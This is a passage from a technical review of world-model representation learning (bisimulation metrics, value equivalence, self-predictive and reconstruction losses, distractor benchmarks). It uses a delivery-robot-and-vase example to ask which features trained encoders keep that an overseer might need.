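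Adding artificial reward differences doesn't solve the problem. To prevent the collapse that sparse rewards cause, *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the actual reward gap with the gap between two random draws from a learned reward predictor, whose spread has a fixed minimum. This keeps distances above zero even where every reward is zero. But if the predictor gives the same distribution for a room with a standing vase and a room with a broken one, the expected gap between them is the same as between two rooms with standing vases. The encoder could meet this target by spreading states out along any feature, including the television picture.

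### Differences that the policy never meets

Castro's remedy for the pessimism is the on-policy metric, which replaces the worst action with the average behaviour of one policy π:

d^π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ · W₁(P^π(· | s), P^π(· | t); d^π)

Here R^π is the average reward and P^π the distribution over next states, both under policy π. If π never takes an action, the consequences of that action do not affect the distance. If the robot's policy always uses the detour, the robot moves the same way and earns the same rewards whether or not shards block the straight route, so the distance between the two rooms drops from at least 0.82 to zero.

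Merging these states does no harm while the robot follows that policy. But an overseer may want to know what would happen on the straight route, and a world model that plans from these latent states would have to make the same prediction whether that route is clear or blocked. Castro proves that the on-policy distance is an upper bound on the difference in value between two states, but only for the value of π itself.

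The on-policy metric can also give the vase the least weight when the policy is about to break it. With the lasting penalty of 0.1 per step, the distance between a standing and a broken vase is still 10 for a policy that avoids the vase. If the policy will hit the vase in five steps, the rewards differ for only those five steps, so the distance is 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴), or about 0.49.

Sometimes the merged states call for different actions. In a simpler task, a warning light turns red or green at random at every step, and the robot earns 1 for stopping on red or moving on green and 0 otherwise. Under the metric defined over all actions, red and green are at distance 1. A policy that always responds correctly earns 1 in either case, so the on-policy distance between them is 0. An encoder that matched this distance exactly would give red and green the same representation, and the policy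 could no longer tell them apart. It would then make mistakes, which would increase the on-policy distance again.

*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes this case in general terms, along with its converse, in which bisimilar states end up a positive distance apart because the policy treats them differently. If a robot happens to slow down whenever it sees a broken vase, the on-policy distance between states with and without the broken vase would be positive, even though the vase doesn't affect the delivery. An on-policy metric can also retain a distractor such as a television if the robot slows down for certain programmes.

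Because the metric depends on the policy, the information it preserves can change during training. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) proves that, in the simplest case, no distance changes by more than 2c_R / (1 − c_T)² times the largest difference between the old and new action probabilities, where c_R and c_T weight the reward and the next state. With weights of 1 and 0.99, the factor is 20,000. Since no distance can exceed 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, this limit is informative only if the two policies differ by less than half a percentage point in every state. Real changes may be far smaller than the limit, but the theory does not rule out large ones.

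Lax bisimulation can also merge states because it allows different actions to match. If two rooms are mirror images, turning left in one can match turning right in the other, and the distance between them is zero. The latent state then need not record which side of the room the robot is driving on. According to Zurek and colleagues, lax distances are never larger than ordinary bisimulation distances, so an exact lax encoder keeps the same information or less.

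### Value equivalence and training on more tasks

MuZero's loss measures rewards, values and the choices of its search, and contains no distance between states. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define which models are good enough for this sort of planning. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which takes a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, and looks one step ahead:

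T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ · v(S′) ]

The right-hand side is the expected reward for the next action A plus the discounted value of v at the state S′ that follows. Given a set of policies and a set of functions v, a model is value-equivalent to the environment if both give the same right-hand side for every policy and function in those sets. Other errors in the model don't affect value equivalence.

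Each additional policy or function is one more requirement, so adding them can shrink the set of acceptable models but never enlarge it. Grimm and colleagues also put a number on this. If the model already has the rewards right, and there are |S| states, |A| actions, m policies and k functions, the transition probabilities have at most

|S| · (|S| · |A| − m · k)

free dimensions left. The policies and functions must be linearly independent, meaning roughly that none is a weighted mixture of the others.

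A world with a robot in one of two positions and a vase that is either intact or broken has four states. If the robot has two actions, a complete description of the transitions needs 24 numbers, three for each of the eight combinations of state and action. If two policies cover both actions (m = 2) and every function depends only on the robot's position, at most two functions are independent, and 4 × (8 − 4) = 16 dimensions stay free, all of which concern the vase. The model has to predict the robot's next position correctly, but it may wrongly predict that the vase survives a collision or shatters when the robot turns round.

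A third function that does depend on the vase reduces the free dimensions to 8. A fourth independent function reduces them to zero, which leaves only the true model. More generally, if the sets contain all policies and all functions, only a perfect model qualifies.

Value equivalence is less demanding in practice than that last result may suggest, because an agent trained on one reward uses only value functions, each of which gives the total reward that some policy will collect. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) studies models that only have to get these functions right. Several different models can be acceptable even if the set of policies contains every policy. All of them are good enough for planning, because the best policy in any such model is also the best policy in the real environment.

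The later paper also shows that a model may give part of the state any behaviour at all if that part makes no difference to the value of any policy in the set. The paper's example is the background of an image. The result also covers the vase, however many policies the set contains, provided that their actions don't depend on the vase, because a delivery then has the same value whether the vase is standing or broken. A policy that reacts to the vase would be an exception because its value could depend on the vase's condition. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on value errors of this kind, which suggests that the result is relevant to at least one system in use.

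Unlike an exact bisimulation encoder, which has to merge the two rooms, a value-equivalent model is free to keep the vase. It may do so by accident, but its loss would be just as low if it didn't.

Training on more tasks can limit what information the model is free to drop, because each new reward brings new value functions. If the robot must also learn to tidy the room and loses reward for broken objects, its model has to predict what happens to the vase. Adding a hundred delivery addresses would not have the same effect, since the values of those deliveries could still depend only on the robot, the parcel and the obstacles. The number of tasks matters less than whether any task depends on the information the overseer wants.

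Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for bisimulation. They prove that an exact encoder keeps the causes of present and future reward, and therefore supports a new task whose reward has no additional causes. An encoder trained for walking should work for running, but it would not work for picking up objects, because objects don't affect the walking reward and the encoder would ignore them.

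### Predictable features and relevant features

A self-predictive model trained without rewards has no information about which features are relevant, and its loss favours features that the model can predict. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) gives a short proof that this loss can reach its minimum even when the latent state contains nothing about the robot. Suppose each training video has a random background pattern that stays fixed throughout the video but differs between videos. An encoder could copy the pattern into the latent state and ignore everything else. The prediction error would be zero because the predictor would only have to return its input, and the terms that guard against collapse would be zero because the patterns vary between videos.

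The paper tested this on videos of a moving dot. The self-predictive models tracked the dot poorly when the background noise was fixed within each video, but well when the noise changed in every frame. A reconstruction-based model handled both kinds, with noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot, though it needed careful tuning. So "robust to distractors" can mean opposite things for different losses. A self-predictive model ignores a flickering background but may use much of its capacity to encode a still or slowly moving one, while exact bisimulation ignores both.

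The warning light from the earlier example shows the opposite error. A background feature in a smooth video might have two equally common values and keep its current value 99% of the time. Its present value then gives about 0.92 bits of information about its next value, while the light's present colour gives none about its next colour. If the latent state has room for only one bit, self-prediction will favour the background. The bisimulation metric over all actions favours the light instead, because it puts red and green at distance 1 and the two background values at distance 0. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) describes the same contrast and reports an experiment in which reward-free self-predictive models lost a feature like the light.

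Judging each feature by its own predictability is too simple, however. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, prove that an ideally trained self-predictive model chooses a whole set of features at once. Among all the sets S that fit in the latent state, it picks the one whose present values carry the most information about the set's own next values:

S* = argmax I( Yₜ(S) ; Yₜ₊₁(S) )

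where Yₜ(S) stands for the values of the features at time t and I is mutual information.

Suppose the light also controls a door, which opens one step after green and closes one step after red. Neither feature helps to predict its own future, so each scores zero alone. Together they score one bit, because the present light determines the next state of the door. If the latent state has room for only two bits, it will drop the light and door in favor of two background features that persist 99% of the time, which score 1.84 bits. It will keep the light and door if the background features persist only 80% of the time, because two of those score 0.56 bits. An unpredictable light can therefore stay in the latent state if it helps to predict another retained feature and the unrelated background is not too predictable.

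Levy and colleagues tested this with collages of small photographs and a latent state of three numbers. The more a random light influenced which photograph would change next, the more easily a probe could read the light from the latent state. In another test, making one pair of pictures more predictable pushed a second pair out of the latent state, although nothing about the second pair had changed. The theory also accounts for an earlier finding that, in the video game Pong, a self-predictive model encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the fast-moving ball.

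By this standard the vase does fairly well, though not because it is important. It usually stays as it is from one moment to the next, and when the robot knocks it over, the robot's position and action make the fall predictable. However, the wallpaper and furniture are predictable too, and a small latent state may not have room for every steady detail that varies between recordings, including the vase. Levy and colleagues suggest that giving the predictor the agent's actions should favour features the agent can change, which would put the vase ahead of the television. They have not yet tested this with real actions, and their closest experiment used an extra picture in place of the action.

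### From exact encoders to trained networks

The zero-distance proof shows that an exact bisimulation encoder drops information about the vase, but not that a trained network does. The proof's assumptions rarely hold perfectly in a real room. A broken vase might delay the robot by a fraction of a second in one delivery out of a hundred, and any such effect on the reward makes the distance slightly positive.

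Whether a model drops information also depends on its training data. A bisimulation loss pulls two latent states together when it compares scenes whose vases differ but whose rewards and predicted futures are similar. If every vase in the training data is standing, the loss never compares a standing vase with a broken one, and the encoder's response to a broken vase depends on how the network generalises. A value-based loss doesn't directly pull latent states together, so information about the vase may remain simply because training never removed it.

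A small distance between latent states can also preserve information that a distance of zero would remove. Suppose training brings the latent states of the two rooms to within 0.001 of each other, and one number in the latent state is always 0.001 higher when the vase is standing. The difference is negligible for the metric and for the robot's choice of action. But a probe can multiply that number by a thousand, and if random variation in the latent state is smaller than 0.001, the probe will identify the broken vase almost every time.

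## Benchmark scores with background videos and other distractors

Most of the evidence that reconstruction-free models cope well with distractors comes from control benchmarks. In a typical test, researchers train several agents on the same simulated task with an unrelated video playing in the background, then compare their rewards. Unlike the proofs about exact encoders, these scores come from trained networks, but they measure only task performance.

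### How the benchmarks add distractors

Many of these tests build on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated tasks in which an agent controls a simple body, such as a two-legged walker, and can score up to 1,000 points per episode. The original suite has a constant camera view, constant lighting and a single still background. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) points out that every change in the image then reflects a change in something that matters to the task. The suite therefore can't measure how well an agent filters out irrelevant changes.

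Their own benchmark adds such changes to six of the suite's tasks: catching a ball in a cup, swinging a pole upright on a cart, running as a simplified cheetah, spinning an object with a finger, reaching a target with an arm, and walking. The physics stays the same. The backgrounds come from DAVIS 2017, a research collection of short videos. Each kind of change has a static and a dynamic version.

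| What changes | Static setting | Dynamic setting |
|---|---|---|
| Background | one random video frame for the whole episode | the video plays, and reverses at either end so that there are no cuts |
| Colours of all objects | new random colours for each episode | the colours also drift during the episode |
| Camera position and angle | a new random viewpoint for each episode | the camera also drifts during the episode |

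At the "easy" level, agents train with four videos, and with colour and camera changes at a tenth of their full strength. The "medium" level doubles all three.

Stone and colleagues tested only model-free agents, so their scores show how hard the benchmark is but are not evidence about world models. The agents used SAC or QT-Opt, with and without random cropping of the training images. Over five training runs per task, QT-Opt with cropping averaged 820 points on the original tasks and 343 on the easy level with dynamic changes. On the medium level it averaged 103, barely more than an agent whose camera faced away from the scene.

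Several kinds of visual change at once lower an agent's score more than their separate effects suggest. On the dynamic medium level, the same agent kept 52% of its original score with camera changes alone, 91% with colour changes and 83% with video backgrounds. If these effects were independent, it would have kept 39% with all three, but it kept only 13%. Most of the comparisons between world models change only what appears behind or around the agent, so they may overstate how well an agent would do in a real room, where the light also changes and the camera moves.

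A second benchmark, the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, has an easy and a hard set of video backgrounds. The easy set keeps the floor visible, but in the hard set the video fills everything behind the agent, including the floor, so the agent can no longer use the floor's fixed texture as a reference.

*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger et al., 2026) uses the 100 hard clips in a sequential version, which plays each clip in order, and a shuffled version, which shows a randomly chosen frame of the episode's clip at every step. A world model can learn to predict the next frame only in the sequential version, so the two versions test how it responds to predictable and unpredictable distractors.

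### Agents with and without image reconstruction

DBC provided early evidence against reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues compared it with SLAC, which learns a dynamics model by reconstructing images, and with two variants of DBC. One variant replaced the bisimulation loss with a reconstruction loss, and the other replaced it with a contrastive loss. These variants are the fairest comparison because they share DBC's architecture.

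The tests covered nine control tasks, with ten training runs per method. On plain backgrounds, SLAC generally did best. When coloured circles drifted across the background, DBC's scores held steady while the other methods' scores began to fall. With real background videos from the Kinetics collection, DBC did substantially better than the rest. An agent trained with the drifting circles also coped with the real videos, which it had never seen.

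DBC also did well in a driving simulator, where the agent had to drive as far as possible along a highway with 20 other vehicles. DBC averaged 179 metres. Plain SAC, which has no separate loss for its encoder, came second with 123 metres, and DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and its own next latent state, averaged 107. The reconstruction and contrastive variants did poorly. This experiment used only three training runs per method.

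Zhang and colleagues then tested whether an encoder trained for one reward would work for another. They trained it on walking, froze it, and used it to train new policies for standing and running, again with ten runs. The encoder worked for both, as their theorem about new rewards predicts, since standing and running depend on the same body as walking. A more relevant test for an overseer would reward the new policy for keeping intact an object that made no difference to walking.

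*DreamerPro* (2021), by Deng, Jang and Ahn, extended the comparison to Dreamer-style world models. It replaces image reconstruction with a loss based on prototypes, which are learned reference vectors to which the model assigns each image. The paper reports better accuracy and robustness than Dreamer on both plain and natural backgrounds, and an improvement over Temporal Predictive Coding, which also doesn't reconstruct images. Removing the decoder can't explain the second gain, so the choice of replacement loss must matter too.

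Two papers from September 2026 provide further comparisons. Li compared the contrastive world model described earlier with the original Dreamer and with a self-predictive variant called Momentum Prediction. All three learned a policy in the same way. Li trained each model on three tasks for a million steps, with three runs per task.

On plain backgrounds, the three agents ended with similar scores. With coloured balls bouncing in the background, the contrastive model matched or beat Dreamer on two of the three tasks, and its lead was clearest on cheetah running. The abstract's claim that it "substantially outperforms" Dreamer once distractors appear is therefore too strong for this setting. With full-colour Kinetics videos, the contrastive model did substantially better on all three tasks, while Dreamer made little progress.

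Momentum Prediction, which is also reconstruction-free, barely improved during training in either distractor setting, so removing the decoder did not make it robust. Li suggests that the model lowered its loss by encoding the distractors' motion. If so, this is the weakness that the theory predicts for self-predictive models.

Li's baseline is several years old, and Li acknowledges that the experiments are small. The *STARWM* paper compares STARWM with the much newer DreamerV3 and the reconstruction-free R2-Dreamer. STARWM keeps an image decoder but sends only selected parts of the image into the latent state that the agent uses for prediction. By default, it selects these parts without using rewards, while a variant, STARWM-R, also uses reward prediction.

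The table gives average scores from three training runs per task. The last column is the mean of the six tasks.

| Background and model | Walk | Run | Cheetah | Cart and pole | Finger | Ball in cup | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: DreamerV3 | 954 | 750 | 895 | 840 | 555 | 965 | 826 |
| Sequential: DreamerV3 | 327 | 95 | 73 | 160 | 218 | 118 | 165 |
| Sequential: R2-Dreamer | 936 | 472 | 427 | 652 | 600 | 359 | 574 |
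| Sequential: STARWM | 905 | 379 | 453 | 309 | 465 | 114 | 437 |
| Sequential: STARWM-R | 857 | 503 | 405 | 771 | 391 | 304 | 538 |
| Shuffled: DreamerV3 | 517 | 191 | 213 | 144 | 391 | 23 | 247 |
| Shuffled: R2-Dreamer | 158 | 57 | 150 | 140 | 98 | 239 | 140 |
| Shuffled: STARWM | 851 | 435 | 469 | 563 | 414 | 98 | 472 |
| Shuffled: STARWM-R | 873 | 536 | 432 | 651 | 460 | 303 | 542 |

With sequential background video, R2-Dreamer beat DreamerV3 on all six tasks, and its mean score was more than three times as high. This is the best recent support for the claim that reconstruction-free models handle background video better.

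Two of those six results are less certain than the rest. R2-Dreamer's average of 359 for catching the ball has a standard deviation of 405, which would be consistent with one run that nearly solved the task and two that failed. In the finger task, the version of DreamerV3 used here scored 555 on a plain background, compared with 886 in DreamerV3's own paper, so the baseline may be unusually weak there. The differences on the other four tasks are much larger than the variation between runs.

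Removing the decoder also saves computing time. For three million steps of training with sequential video, R2-Dreamer needed about 26 hours per task on one graphics processor, and DreamerV3 needed about 104. These times depend partly on how well each program was written. Li also found that training was faster without a decoder. Developers may therefore drop the decoder even if their robot will never face a distracting background.

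### When the video frames are out of order

The ranking changes when the video frames are shuffled. R2-Dreamer's mean score falls from 574 to 140, and it scores below DreamerV3 on five of the six tasks. Some of the fall may reflect shorter training, because the agents trained for one million steps with shuffled video and three million with sequential video. But DreamerV3's training was shortened by the same amount and it improved on four tasks, so training time can't explain why the ranking changed.

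Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues suggest that R2-Dreamer's loss suits backgrounds that change smoothly and gets little useful signal from random ones. This is nearly the reverse of the earlier result for self-predictive models, which performed well with noise that changed in every frame and badly with noise that stayed fixed. The findings are compatible because R2-Dreamer matches each latent state to the current image, whereas those models predicted a later one. Still, we can infer little about which backgrounds a model can handle just from knowing that it is reconstruction-free.

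DreamerV3's improvement with shuffled video may come from its representation loss, which penalises information that the model can't predict, such as the order of frames in a shuffled clip. The scores alone can't confirm this.

STARWM's scores show that a model with an image decoder can be robust too. The default version averaged 437 with sequential video and 472 with shuffled video, and STARWM-R averaged 538 and 542. With sequential video, STARWM-R was roughly level with R2-Dreamer, and the paper estimates a 46% chance that a random run of STARWM-R beats a random run of R2-Dreamer.

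These results suggest that the damage comes from encoding the whole image in the latent state used for control, not from having a decoder. This weakens the case for giving up decoded images, which an overseer could inspect, to gain robustness.

However, dividing the latent state does not guarantee robustness. The same comparison included two methods that reconstruct images: Denoised MDPs, which sort features by controllability and reward, and Iso-Dream++, which separates controllable from uncontrollable changes. With sequential video they averaged 96 and 55, below DreamerV3's 165. With shuffled video they averaged 109 and 105, again below DreamerV3. STARWM selects regions earlier, while the image features still have a spatial layout, and prevents the reconstruction loss from influencing the selection.

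### How much the bisimulation loss contributes

It is unclear whether the bisimulation loss explains DBC's early lead over reconstruction. Luo and colleagues compared DBC and four related methods with SAC and DeepMDP in 370 combinations of task and distraction, 140 of them with image inputs. RAP, one of the methods related to DBC, did best on the image tasks. But SAC and DeepMDP, which don't use a bisimulation loss, were strong baselines. That fits the isolated test described earlier, where the bisimulation loss added little.

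They also found that greyscale background videos, the kind used in DBC's original tests, added little difficulty. Random noise in every pixel was much harder. A high score with a greyscale video may therefore be weak evidence that an agent can ignore distractors, especially if nobody has compared it with the score of a well-tuned simple method.

Luo and colleagues also criticize earlier studies because most tested agents only on videos the agents had not seen in training. An agent that fails such a test may have learned well despite a distracting background but be unable to handle a new one. They therefore test agents on both familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds.

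The study weakens the claim that bisimulation makes these methods robust. But it includes no reconstruction-based world model, and its version of DeepMDP leaves out the image reconstruction loss that the original method used for Atari games. It therefore provides little evidence against the wider claim that agents do better if they don't have to reconstruct a moving background.

In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) tested bisimulation in a different setting, where the agent trains without rewards and plans towards a goal image. They started from DINO-WM, a self-predictive model built on DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on a large image collection. They added a small encoder that compresses DINOv2's output to less than a tenth of its size, and trained it with a bisimulation loss that has no reward term.

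One task was to steer a ball through a maze. The researchers trained the models on the original background, then changed the colours or added moving dots at test time. A third model, also based on DINO-WM, had altered colours and colour gradients in 40% of its training data. The table shows how many of 50 attempts succeeded, calculated from the reported success rates.

| Model | Original | Slight change | Colour gradient | Large colour change | Large gradient | Moving dots |
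|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 40 | 36 | 30 | 28 | 24 | 39 |
| DINO-WM with varied training backgrounds | 41 | 41 | 41 | 34 | 32 | 41 |
| With the bisimulation encoder | 39 | 40 | 38 | 43 | 39 | 41 |

DINO-WM lost up to 40% of its successes when the background changed, even though it doesn't learn by reconstructing images. The bisimulation encoder prevented nearly all of that drop. Training on varied backgrounds also recovered much of the lost performance, without any change to the loss function, but it helped less with the large background gradient, which was outside the training range. DINO-WM lost only one success in 50 with the moving dots, so this task provides almost no evidence about moving distractors.

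The second task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, gives better evidence about moving distractors. With only 1,000 training samples, DINO-WM succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts on the original background and 6 of 50 with moving dots. The version with the bisimulation encoder fell only from 18 to 15, so the better choice depends on whether the robot will work around distractors.

A robust result with this loss does not show that the encoder has learned a true bisimulation metric. The loss is close to DBC's loss with the reward-difference term removed, so an encoder that fit it exactly would map every image to the same latent state, just as DBC can collapse before the agent finds any reward.

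To prevent this collapse, Toso and colleagues add a term that keeps the latent states spread out. Later in training, they exclude from this term the direction in which the latent states vary most, because they found that this direction mostly encodes the background. The encoder's robustness therefore depends on both this choice and the loss for predicting the next latent state. Without a reward term, the earlier proof that an exact encoder drops the vase doesn't apply, but nothing in the loss specifically makes the encoder keep the vase either.

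Across these studies, not reconstructing the whole image is still an advantage against newer baselines when a background video plays in order. The advantage is not general, since R2-Dreamer loses it when the frames are shuffled and Momentum Prediction never had it. The evidence for bisimulation is weaker. There is also little evidence for reward-free models. According to Li, for example, LeWorldModel was tested in four visually simple environments with still backgrounds.

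### Objects that the score does not count

All these benchmarks score agents by reward or task success, so a model can drop any feature that affects neither without lowering the agent's score. The added distractors are also outside the agent's control, which Stone and colleagues make part of their definition of a distraction. The benchmarks therefore test features like the television, but not ones like the vase, which the robot can break.

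Suppose two delivery robots have world models that record the parcel and the timed door perfectly. One model leaves out only the television, while the other also leaves out the vase. Both robots take the 20-step straight route, knock over the vase and score 0.82, so a benchmark based only on this score cannot distinguish the two models. Harder videos or more training runs would not help, because they would only measure more precisely how well the robots perform despite the television.

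A missing object does affect the score if the task depends on that object. Default STARWM, for example, tends to select parts of the image that the agent's actions change directly or that stay consistent over time. The ball in the ball-and-cup task fits neither description well, because it moves only as a result of the cup's motion. STARWM scored 948 on this task with a plain background, but 114 with sequential video and 98 with shuffled video. Selecting parts of the image by reward prediction raised these scores to 304 and 303.

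The same happened with the target in the reaching task, which stays still throughout an episode. Default STARWM scored 690 with shuffled video but only 391 with sequential video, where the model encoded the steady background at the expense of the target. Adding reward prediction raised the sequential score to 789. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues could find and fix these failures because the reward depends on the ball and the target. Reward prediction wouldn't help with the vase, because predicting the delivery reward requires no information about the vase.

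Even damage that the reward counts can be hard to see in the total. In DBC's driving test, each unit of collision impulse subtracts 0.0001 points, while each metre of progress adds one point. DBC drove 72 metres farther than DeepMDP on average, but its crash intensity was higher, at 2,673 compared with 1,958. If crash intensity is in the same units as the reward's collision impulse, the difference subtracts only about 0.07 points, which seven centimetres of progress would offset.

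The driving test also includes situations that are equivalent for the agent but not for an overseer. In a plot of DBC's latent states, scenes with an obstacle on the right lie close together, whether the obstacle is a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. Zhang and colleagues present this as a success, because the car should avoid all three. A person checking the plan would want to know which the car might hit, a wall or a vehicle with people in it. The plot doesn't prove that this information is missing, since a probe might still find small differences between nearby latent states.

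A high score also doesn't prove that a model has dropped the distractor, because the agent's policy may ignore the numbers in the latent state that describe the television. An agent can also score poorly when its model contains all the relevant information, if it has failed to learn a good policy from it. Researchers therefore have to examine the latent states directly to find out what a model has kept. To test whether it keeps things like the vase, they also need a task with an object that the agent can change without affecting its reward.

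## A controlled experiment on which features survive training

In June 2026, Pendharkar published a small experiment that includes such a feature. Pendharkar trained one encoder design with several different losses and tested what information each encoder retained. The feature could be controllable or not, and relevant to reward or not, and the experiment covers all four combinations, including the vase's.

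### A one-bit patch

The main environment produces 12-by-12-pixel greyscale images. A 3-by-3-pixel patch in one corner has two possible states, so it carries one bit. A pattern of overlapping stripes behind the patch shifts in the same way at every step. An encoder can learn to predict the stripes perfectly, but not necessarily the patch.

Each version of the environment contains one patch. The agent's action changes a controllable patch, while an uncontrollable patch keeps its value with probability p at each step. If the patch is reward-relevant, the agent earns 1 for choosing the action that matches it and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant patch doesn't affect the reward.

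The probability p sets how predictable an uncontrollable patch is. At p = 0.5 its next value is a coin flip, and at p = 1 it never changes. The best action depends on a relevant patch at every value of p, so Pendharkar can vary predictability while holding relevance fixed. In a second environment with 32 by 32 pixel images, a self-predictive encoder recorded the patch perfectly at p = 1. At p = 0.5, a probe read it correctly only 61% of the time on average. A reconstruction-based encoder recorded the patch perfectly at every value of p. The main results all use p = 0.5, the hardest case for self-prediction.

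### Six losses and three measures

Every encoder has the same architecture, a latent state of 128 numbers, and 4,000 training steps on 20,000 recorded transitions, so only the loss differs. One encoder learns by reconstructing the image, another by self-prediction alone, and a third by self-prediction with a predictor that also receives the agent's action. Two more learn to infer the agent's action (inverse dynamics), and the last adds reward prediction to self-prediction. Pendharkar also trains a supervised reference on the patch's true value to show that the encoder can record it.

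The main measure is the accuracy of a linear probe on the frozen latent states. Chance accuracy is 50%, and Pendharkar counts the patch as retained if the probe reaches 75%.

A second measure uses a small nonlinear network to estimate the mutual information between the latent state and the patch, which helps catch information that a linear probe can't separate. The maximum for one bit is ln 2, about 0.693 nats. In a gridworld version of the test, for example, one of the inverse-dynamics encoders scored only 52% on the probe, but its estimated mutual information averaged 0.11 nats, about a sixth of the maximum.

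The third measure, effective rank, checks whether the whole latent state has collapsed:

effective rank = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is direction i's share of the total spread of the latent states, computed from their singular values. The effective rank is 40 if the latent states spread equally along 40 directions, and 1 if they all lie along one direction. In the main environment, the encoders that lost the uncontrollable, relevant patch had effective ranks between 38 and 42, so they still encoded plenty of other information.

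### What each encoder kept

The table shows the probe's accuracy, averaged over three training runs, with the standard deviation where it is not zero. Each column heading also includes the matching item from the delivery robot's room.

| Loss | Controllable, relevant (parcel) | Uncontrollable, relevant (timed door) | Controllable, irrelevant (vase) | Uncontrollable, irrelevant (television) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
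| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-prediction | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.52 ± 0.02 |
| Self-prediction, given the action | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.52 ± 0.03 |
| Controllability-based (inverse dynamics) | 0.67 ± 0.23 | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.23 | 0.52 ± 0.02 |
| Inverse dynamics, informative actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 ± 0.03 |
| Self-prediction with reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.52 ± 0.02 |
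| Supervised reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reconstruction preserved all four types of feature, including the television's type. Plain self-prediction preserved none of them, and self-prediction with reward added preserved only the two relevant types.

The last result contradicts the paper's introduction, which says that every loss keeps controllable, relevant features and calls this case trivial. In the table, self-prediction performs at chance on these features, with or without the action. The table is more reliable, because the caption of the matching chart also says that purely self-predictive losses retain nothing when the actions are random.

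An older experiment also supports the table. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, used a video game in which the agent moves a gripper to catch falling fruit and has to open it in time. The gripper is therefore both controllable and relevant. They trained encoders on 50,000 transitions with random actions. When the loss related present to future latent states without using the action, the encoder's output predicted whether the gripper was open no better than chance. The agent could at best move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random.

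So self-prediction missed every kind of patch in Pendharkar's test, not just the uncontrollable, relevant ones, probably because every patch was unpredictable. An uncontrollable patch was random by design, and a controllable one depended on random actions. A loss that ignores reward also doesn't distinguish relevant patches from irrelevant ones if the images are the same, which would explain why the scores in these rows match in pairs.

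It is less clear why giving the predictor the action didn't help. Levy and colleagues expect this to favour features that the agent can change, but the encoder still scored 51% on both controllable types. Rakelly and colleagues had better results when they included the action, and their encoder did record the gripper. They used a contrastive loss, which rewards anything that helps identify the correct next image. Pendharkar's loss only requires a varied latent state that is easy to predict, and the stripes alone can provide that. *H-JEPA* (2026) points out that, with this kind of loss, a distractor that moves predictably, such as a clock or a fan, is as easy to predict as a fixed background.

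### Uncontrollable features that matter to the task

Pendharkar focuses on the second column of the table, features that the agent can't control but needs to know about. A self-predictive encoder may lose such a feature even if it is clearly visible and determines which action is best. With random actions, all four reward-free predictive losses scored 51% or 52% on such a feature in the main environment, and the estimated mutual information was zero. In the gridworld, their averages ranged from 51% to 61%, and some varied a lot between runs. The reward-trained encoder scored 100% in both environments.

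Pendharkar increased the latent state from 16 numbers to 1,024, about seven times the number of pixels in the image, but the self-predictive encoder's score rose only from 51% to 56%. Lack of space therefore doesn't explain the loss. Levy and colleagues' theory does, because the patch, unlike the light that controls a door, doesn't help predict anything else.

The abstract says that reward labels on as little as 2% of transitions recover the feature. With 20,000 transitions, that is 400 labels. The results for the main environment are:

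| Share of transitions with a reward label | Number of labels | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 0.72 |
| 2% | 400 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 10% or more | 2,000 or more | 1.00 |

At 2%, the average barely passes the 75% threshold. If a probe is right 77% of the time and errs equally often in both directions, its answer gives about 0.22 bits of information about a one-bit feature. So 2% of labels recovers part of the feature, and 5% recovers all of it. Either figure is low enough to be useful if it holds in larger systems.

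The test also makes the labels unusually informative, because the reward at each step depends directly on the patch at that step. The delivery robot's timed door, by contrast, may affect the reward only many steps later. Rakelly and colleagues prove that adding immediate-reward prediction to inverse dynamics doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps everything the task needs. In their counterexample, two states give the same immediate reward but require different actions to reach a later one. An encoder can merge them and still identify every action and predict every immediate reward. The proof does not cover Pendharkar's loss, which also includes a prediction of the next latent state, but it shows why a test with delayed rewards would be more demanding.

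### The vase's column

For an overseer, the most important column is the one for controllable, irrelevant features, which gets little attention in the paper. Pendharkar counts it as a success that the reward-trained encoder leaves these features out, and criticises the controllability-based loss for using capacity on them. That standard is reasonable for control, but leaving them out is a failure for an overseer who wants to know whether the vase will survive.

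The reward-trained encoder scored 51% on this type, compared with 100% for reconstruction. Its estimated mutual information, a nonlinear measure, was also zero, so there was no sign of information that the linear probe had missed. This is direct evidence that a trained encoder can lose a feature of the same type as the vase while keeping everything the task needs.

Plain self-prediction also scored 51% on the patch, so the patch was already missing before the reward term was added. Reward prediction made the encoder keep the relevant features but had no effect on the irrelevant ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether adding reward to an encoder that already records the vase would make it lose the vase.

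A real vase also changes much less than the controllable patch, which changes with the random actions. This should help a self-predictive encoder record the vase, since the encoder recorded the uncontrollable patch perfectly when that patch never changed.

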